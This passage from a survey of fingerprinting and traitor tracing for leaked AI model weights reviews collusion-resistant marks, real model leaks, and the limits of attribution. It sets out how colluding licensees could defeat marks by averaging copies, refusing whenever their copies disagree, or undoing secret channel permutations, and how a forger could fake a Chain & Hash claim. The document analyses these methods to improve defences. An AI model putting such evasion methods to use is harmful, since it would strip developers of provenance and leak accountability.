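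The copies had apparently stored the labels in a few weak neurons. Dropout, which here switched off a random fifth of the neurons during training, spread the labels over more of the network and made every tested coalition traceable again. Identifying one of six colluders who had averaged and pruned their copies took 97 queries on average. *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, by Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González, later reduced the number of queries in most tests by shrinking less important weights before adding the marks, and extended the tests to ten colluders. All this work used the same small digit classifier.

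### Training copies to survive averaging

Dropout did not solve the problem in larger networks. *BlackCATT* therefore makes survival under averaging part of the training. When the aggregator marks participant j's copy, it picks five other participants, averages j's weights with each of theirs in turn, and minimizes

L = CE(Wⱼ, θⱼ) + λ Σₘ min[CE(Wⱼ, θⱼₘ), CE(Wₘ, θⱼₘ)]

Here θⱼ is j's copy, θⱼₘ is the average of j's and m's copies, and Wⱼ is the set of triggers with j's labels. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term trains the copy to output its own labels. The second is small if each averaged network reproduces either member's labels, so it in effect trains the networks to satisfy the marking assumption.

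The aggregator also adjusts the trigger images so that small differences between copies produce different labels. For some network designs, it adds a term that keeps the copies behaving similarly on unrelated images.

The main tests had 20 participants and 250 triggers, which is also the maximum number of queries per investigation. They used two standard image classifiers, VGG16 with ten classes of photographs and ResNet18 with 100. The table gives the share of coalitions in which tracing found no member, for copies leaked at the end of training and for copies leaked much earlier:

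| Network and training round | Accuracy | Missed, 2 colluders | Missed, 5 colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, round 250 | 86.5% | 63% | 100% |
| VGG16, round 1,500 | 87.6% | 0% | 54% |
| ResNet18, round 250 | 68.9% | 8% | 82% |
| ResNet18, round 1,500 | 70.2% | 0% | 0% |

Copies from early in training are almost as accurate as the final ones but much harder to trace. This is a serious weakness in federated learning, where participants receive copies throughout training. A developer who distributes a finished model can wait until the marks are strong enough.

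The training simulates only averages of two copies, but the marks also mostly survived when colluders took whole layers from different copies. In a harder test, the colluders averaged their copies, pruned the result and fine-tuned it on all their data. Tracing was still likely to succeed against up to three colluders on the ten-class photograph dataset and up to four on the 100-class one.

*BlackCATT* tests its method only on classifiers, whose answers come from a fixed list of labels. It suggests that a generative model would need an additional private component to convert its outputs into labels. The method also requires a trusted aggregator with access to every copy. A developer that produces all the copies already has this access, but if licensees sign up one at a time, it can adjust only the newest copy to work with those already delivered.

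### Sharing key-response pairs at random

Nasery and colleagues propose a method for language models that lets the developer mark each copy independently of the others. It addresses coalitions that run their copies side by side. Such a coalition can detect a key that triggers a fingerprint in only one copy, because that copy's answer differs from the rest. If no two recipients share a fingerprint, the coalition can hide every fingerprint by refusing to answer whenever its copies disagree.

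The developer therefore prepares M key-response pairs and puts each pair in each copy with probability p. To trace a leak, it sends all M keys to the suspect model. For every secret response it receives, it gives one point to each recipient whose copy contains that pair, then names the recipient with the highest score.

The proof that this works assumes that when all the copies in a coalition give the same output, the coalition gives that output too, which is the marking assumption applied to answers. The assumption is reasonable if the coalition can recognize keys only by comparing copies, but the evasion methods that Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested in 2025 can suppress secret responses without comparing copies.

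Nasery and colleagues tested the assignment method with M = 2,048, p = 0.243 and N = 2,048 recipients. The expected scores that follow are calculations from these settings, not results from the paper. A single leaker's copy contains about Mp = 498 pairs, so the leaker scores about 498. An innocent recipient has each of those pairs with probability p and scores about Mp² = 121. (The paper's text prints these expectations with N in place of M, which makes no difference in this example because the two are equal.) For three colluders, the scores depend on how they reply when their copies disagree:

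| Reply to disagreement | Secret responses given | Each traitor's score | Innocent recipient's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority's answer | 885 | 315 | 215 |
| Majority's answer | 304 | 212 | 74 |
| Refusal | 29 | 29 | 7 |

Refusal hides the most evidence, but the 29 pairs that all three copies share are still enough to identify the traitors. An innocent recipient would need all 29 to tie with them, and the chance of that is far below one in a trillion. In experiments, Nasery and colleagues detected three colluders almost perfectly once M exceeded about 2,048. This held even when the coalition gave some extra secret responses to raise innocent recipients' scores.

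Each additional colluder reduces the number of shared pairs to about a quarter of what it was. Four colluders who refuse whenever they disagree leave about seven shared pairs, and five leave fewer than two. If two pairs remain, about 6% of innocent recipients have both, so about 120 of them would tie with the traitors.

The general bound shows the same steep growth. To identify at least one member of any coalition of up to K recipients, with at most a probability δ of failure, the developer needs

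M = O(2ᴷ Kᴷ⁺¹ log(N/δ))

M grows only logarithmically with the number of recipients, but much faster with the number of colluders, K. The proof sets p to 1/(2K), so all K copies share only a fraction 1/(2K)ᴷ of the pairs. With the constants from the proof, 100 recipients and a 1% chance of failure, M is about 1,300 for two colluders, 26,000 for three and 650,000 for four. With four colluders, each copy would hold about 81,000 pairs, more than three times the largest number that Nasery and colleagues inserted into a model. The experiments show that fewer pairs can work in practice, but the guarantee becomes impractical beyond three colluders.

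Nasery and colleagues reply that large coalitions are unlikely because running K copies takes K times as much compute as running one. This is true if the coalition runs every copy in full. It could use less compute by comparing only the first token of each answer, where Nasery and colleagues' method places the secret response. Averaging the copies' weights avoids the extra compute because it produces a single model, which takes the same compute per query as one copy, however many copies are averaged.

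It is also unclear whether the guarantee covers averaging. For averaged copies, the assumption about unanimous answers would require that a pair survives whenever all the copies contain it, which Nasery and colleagues did not test. The evidence from the digit classifiers conflicts. The marking assumption held for about 95% of triggers in the 2023 experiments, but ordinary training failed almost completely in the federated ones. A developer could test whether shared pairs survive by averaging several of its own marked copies before release and querying the result.

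Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work. A rough calculation suggests that the outcome depends on how many pairs fine-tuning erases. Suppose three colluders fine-tune their copies separately, and each copy keeps 77% of its pairs, as in the earlier test with 1,024 pairs. If the losses are independent, about 13 of the 29 shared pairs survive in all three, which is enough to trace the leak. If each copy keeps only half its pairs, fewer than four survive, and some innocent recipients would probably tie with the traitors.

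### Making combined copies malfunction

Fei and colleagues try to make averaging useless instead of tracing its results. Their method relies on the ability of different weights to compute the same function. One layer of a network passes its results to the next through numbered channels. If the developer reorders the channels and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, the output stays the same. The developer can also double the values in a channel and halve the next layer's weights for that channel, or reverse the signs of both.

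The developer applies a different secret combination of these changes to 128 channels in each recipient's copy. Every copy works normally on its own, but averaging two copies mixes unrelated channels. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. Images from an average of two copies had an FID of 23.6 without the changes and 79.5 with them.

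They also tried three non-linear ways of combining two copies. One picks each weight at random from either copy, another keeps the weight with the larger absolute value, and the third uses a power mean, which gives larger weights more influence. All three ruined the combined model's images. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures similarity to the unmarked model's images, was 5–6 decibels, compared with about 32 for an intact marked copy.

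This defence does not make the colluders easier to identify, since each member's fingerprint still matches at only about 75% of positions after two copies are averaged. It also has no effect on a coalition that runs its copies side by side, because each copy still works.

Colluders might be able to undo the changes before averaging. In Fei and colleagues' equations, all copies start with the same filters, the sets of weights that produce the channels, and the secret changes only reorder and rescale them, so each filter in one copy should be a multiple of a filter in the other. Colluders could compare all 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs, match the proportional filters, and calculate the scale and sign from their ratio. Fei and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind. They argue that undoing the changes is infeasible because 128 channels allow more than 10²⁹² combinations of orders and signs,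 but colluders would face that many only if they had to guess the whole arrangement at once.

They also tested fine-tuning only on single copies, where more than 90% of the fingerprint bits remained readable after 10,000 steps. Colluders might instead fine-tune an averaged copy to repair the damage caused by averaging. The secret changes affect only one small module near the end of the image generator, so the repair might not take much training.

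## What a match proves, and when tracing is worth using

A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning and collusion links a leaked copy to the copy the developer prepared for one recipient. The developer needs other evidence to show who leaked it and why, and two well-known language model leaks illustrate the difference.

### The Mistral and LLaMA leaks

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and people guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantized". A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model".

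Mensch did not say whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer, or whether it was a fingerprint or an ownership watermark common to all copies. His statement is consistent with Mistral finding the customer through the mark, through its delivery records or because the employee admitted to the leak. Part of his account probably came from other evidence, because a mark that identifies a customer's copy can't show that an employee posted it.

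The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA left a trace of the leaker, but probably not in the weights. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that the leaker had included a "unique identifier code in the leaked model", which Meta used to track leakers. Shawn Presser, an AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), gave a more specific account. While downloading the leaked files, he found a working download link in them that Meta had sent to the leaker. He expected that Meta could identify the leaker by looking up the link in its records.

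Presser also noted, in shawwn's instructions for downloading the model, that the files he got from the link were identical to the leaked ones. Both sets came from the same recipient's link, so this doesn't show whether Meta marked copies individually. Better evidence comes from llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA. In March 2023, *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now"* (Walter and Rusnak, 2023) restored its public list of checksums, short codes that change completely if even one bit of a file changes. The list has a single checksum for each original LLaMA file, and all users are instructed to compare their downloads with it. If Meta had marked each recipient's weights, this check would have failed for nearly everyone, so the copies were almost certainly identical.

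Presser published the leaker's link, and other people could download LLaMA through it until Meta shut it off about two hours later. If Meta had marked the files separately for each link, everyone who used this one would have received a copy with the leaker's fingerprint.

### From a match to blame

To blame recipient A for a leak, a developer has to establish three things:

1. The leaked copy derives from the one prepared for A.
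2. It escaped from A's control, and not from the developer's own systems or during delivery.
3. A leaked it deliberately or failed to protect it properly.

The fingerprint is evidence only for the first step. A tracing code's false-accusation rate measures only the risk of getting that step wrong.

Suppose an intruder breaks into A's servers, copies the weights and posts them online. The developer will read exactly the same fingerprint as if A's director had posted them. In terms of probability, the match changes the odds between these explanations as follows:

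odds after the match = odds before the match × P(match | A leaked it) / P(match | an intruder stole it from A)

A match is equally likely whether the recipient leaked the copy deliberately or someone stole it from them, so it doesn't change the odds between the two. If investigators thought theft and a deliberate leak were equally likely before they read the mark, they should still think so afterwards, even if the chance of a false match is one in a million.

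Investigators would have to settle the question with server logs, records of large outgoing transfers and interviews. A more detailed mark can help them know where to look. For example, the forensic watermark of Brown and colleagues records when and where a server loaded its copy, so investigators would know which machine's logs to check. But it would not show who had been using the machine.

Cryptographers had recognized this limit by 1997, when Pfitzmann and Waidner wrote in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* that a real trial would have to consider "whether someone could have stolen the data item from an honest buyer". A developer can avoid part of the problem with a licence that makes A liable whenever A's copy escapes from A's systems. The developer would still have to prove that the copy escaped from A, but not that A was careless or dishonest.

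Some incidents leave no copy to examine. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing…* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, April 2026) describes how members of a private Discord chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. Bloomberg reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier data breach to guess where the model was located. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment.

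The group reportedly used the model where it was already running, and Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions no theft of weights, although the headline says "leaked". In such a case, there is no leaked copy for a mark in the weights to identify. A black-box test would not help either, because authorized and unauthorized users of the same hosted copy receive answers with the same mark. The developer has to rely on account records, which may not narrow the search much. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

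### When the developer could have leaked the copy

A recipient can also argue that the leak came from the developer. In most marking schemes, the developer produces every copy, and even if it deletes the copies after delivery, it can rebuild any of them from the original weights and its records of the marks. The developer, one of its employees, or an intruder in its systems could therefore release a recipient's copy to frame that recipient.

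The cryptographer Birgit Pfitzmann raised this objection to the early schemes for pay television. As Naor and Pinkas describe it, a corrupt company could build a pirate decoder with an honest subscriber's keys, pretend to discover it, and accuse the subscriber. Naor and Pinkas replied that many kinds of service provider could already fabricate such evidence, but there was little sign that any had.

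This reply is plausible for model developers too, since few would give away a valuable model just to harm a customer. But a guilty recipient can still claim that the developer leaked the copy, and the fingerprint does not refute this. Pfitzmann and Waidner point out that the merchant learns who the traitor is but cannot convince anyone else, because the merchant could also have produced the leaked copy.

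Pfitzmann's solution was asymmetric tracing, in which the distributor never sees the finished copy. Pfitzmann and Waidner describe a version for digital files that works roughly as follows:

1. The buyer signs a description of the purchase with a secret digital-signature key.
2. The buyer sends the merchant a commitment to this signature, which hides it but prevents the buyer from changing it later, and proves that the hidden signature is valid.
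3. The buyer and merchant carry out a joint computation that embeds the signature in the file. Only the buyer receives the result.
4. If the file turns up elsewhere, the merchant extracts the signature and shows it to an arbiter.

The merchant could not have forged the signature, so the arbiter knows that the file came from the buyer's copy. This does not prove that the buyer leaked it, because an intruder who stole the file and posted it would expose the same signature. Pfitzmann and Sadeghi (2000) therefore overstate this kind of proof when they compare it to a signed statement that reads "I redistributed".

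These schemes also require a lot of computation. Naor and Pinkas judged Pfitzmann's original construction inefficient because it relies on general-purpose methods for joint computation on secret data. Pfitzmann and Waidner regarded their constructions mainly as proof that such schemes can exist. For model weights, the difficulty depends on the mark. A developer can write some white-box marks by adding small shifts to the weights, and cryptographers have efficient ways to add encrypted numbers. Key-response pairs require training, which would be much harder to do on encrypted data. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) reports that fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data, often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times more computing than the same work on unencrypted data.

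A simpler safeguard would be to have an independent organization mark the copies, deliver them and keep the codewords secret. The developer then couldn't reproduce a recipient's copy, but both sides would have to trust the organization.

Developers and recipients can also end up in court over who owns a model. If the evidence is just a list of questions and unusual answers, anyone can query a model, record its answers and later present the list as a secret fingerprint. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a method meant to prevent this by not letting the claimant choose the answers.

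The developer writes ten questions and a list of 256 short responses, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function turns any text into an unpredictable but reproducible number. The developer applies one to each question together with the full sets of questions and responses, and the last byte of the result determines which response the model must learn for that question. Changing any question changes the assigned responses to all ten, and the chance that the hashes assign ten particular responses is one in 256¹⁰.

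That figure overstates the protection, because Russinovich and colleagues accept a claim when the model answers at least two of the ten questions correctly. A forger could find nine questions that the model already answers with responses from the list, then keep rewording the tenth until the hashes assign at least two of the nine the responses the model already gives. Each attempt has about a 0.05% chance of success, so this should take about 1,900 attempts, which a computer can make in less than a second.

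Russinovich and colleagues settle competing claims by checking whose fingerprint works on the earliest public version of the model. This check doesn't stop the forgery, because the forger can choose questions that work on that version. If the developer never released the model, the leaked copy may be the earliest public version. The developer could prevent the forgery by depositing a dated hash of its questions with a third party before giving out any copies. The developer could still frame a recipient, because Chain & Hash doesn't prevent the developer from leaking that recipient's copy.

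### Deterring leaks or preventing them

Identifying a leaker does not recover the weights, and a developer can't disable a leaked file the way a broadcaster can disable a pirate decoder. After Meta shut off the leaked LLaMA link, Presser took 90 minutes to put the files on another server. Meta also sent takedown requests, as Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported, but the model kept circulating. In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter to Meta, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked how the company had tried to track LLaMA's distribution and warned that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

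Tracing can still help a developer claim damages, stop supplying a careless recipient and discourage others from leaking. *Traitor Tracing in Content Distribution*, a review of methods for films and television, describes deterrence as a second layer of protection that remains even when copy protection fails. But deterrence requires potential leakers to know about the mark and expect consequences. Mistral's watermark did not prevent the leak of its model, and the company's public response was mild. Mensch jokingly suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the company seemed to have no plans to get the model removed.

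Cheng and colleagues try to make the consequences automatic. Their proposal, first called *OML: Open, Monetizable, and Loyal AI*, would let companies run models on their own machines while the owner still gets paid. In OML 1.0, the version they consider ready for use, a company hosting a model signs a licence, deposits collateral and agrees to report every use to a central platform. Inspectors pose as customers and send secret keys to the host's public service. If the model gives the secret response but the platform has no record of the query, the host loses collateral.

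If a host hides a fraction α of its queries, the chance that n such checks all miss it is (1 − α)ⁿ. A host that hides 5% of its queries has a 0.6% chance of escaping 100 checks. This assumes every key still works. Cheng and colleagues found that when they inserted up to about 2,000 pairs, at least half survived fine-tuning. If exactly half survive, the host's chance of escaping rises to 8%.

This system works best against a known licensee that runs a public service. Someone who downloads a leaked copy has deposited no collateral, and the inspectors cannot query a model on a private computer. To penalize the licensee whose copy leaked, the platform would need a separate fingerprint for each licensee and would face the same disputes about theft and framing. The collateral could also make framing more tempting if the platform or developer kept it.

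Others would rather limit who holds the weights. In 2024, the research organization RAND advised AI developers to centralize all copies of their weights on a few monitored systems. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish cite the Mistral and LLaMA leaks as reasons for tighter control, but argue that outside testers need to do more than send queries. Testers who can only see a model's answers are less reliable at finding inputs that make it misbehave, and they can hardly study its internal workings.

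Volkov and colleagues therefore propose secure reading rooms, like those intelligence agencies use for classified documents. Testers would hand in their phones and have full access to the model, but could not take storage devices in or out. A less strict option is a locked-down laptop that connects to the developer's systems and has no USB ports or other easy ways to export data. They expect reading rooms to be cost-effective in cities with many AI researchers, but leave open how much the inconvenience would slow testers down.

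These measures suit testers better than commercial licensees. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral had shared its model with business partners who were developing applications, not with auditors. A company that serves thousands of customers from its own data centre can't serve them from a reading room, and it may have chosen to hold the weights to avoid sending its data to the developer.

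Cheng and colleagues also consider a design for such companies that uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The weights stay encrypted outside this area, and the processor decrypts them only when the developer authorizes the query. The developer could then cut off a licensee much as a broadcaster cuts off a decoder. The protection depends on the hardware, though, and a licensee who extracted the decrypted weights could leak them like any other file.

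For licensees who need an ordinary copy, fingerprints are useful if the main risk is lost revenue and the licensee has enough money or reputation at stake to fear being caught. They are much less adequate for a model that could help someone cause serious harm. Cheng and colleagues similarly say that penalties after the event can protect an owner's income, but preventing harmful use requires control before the model answers.
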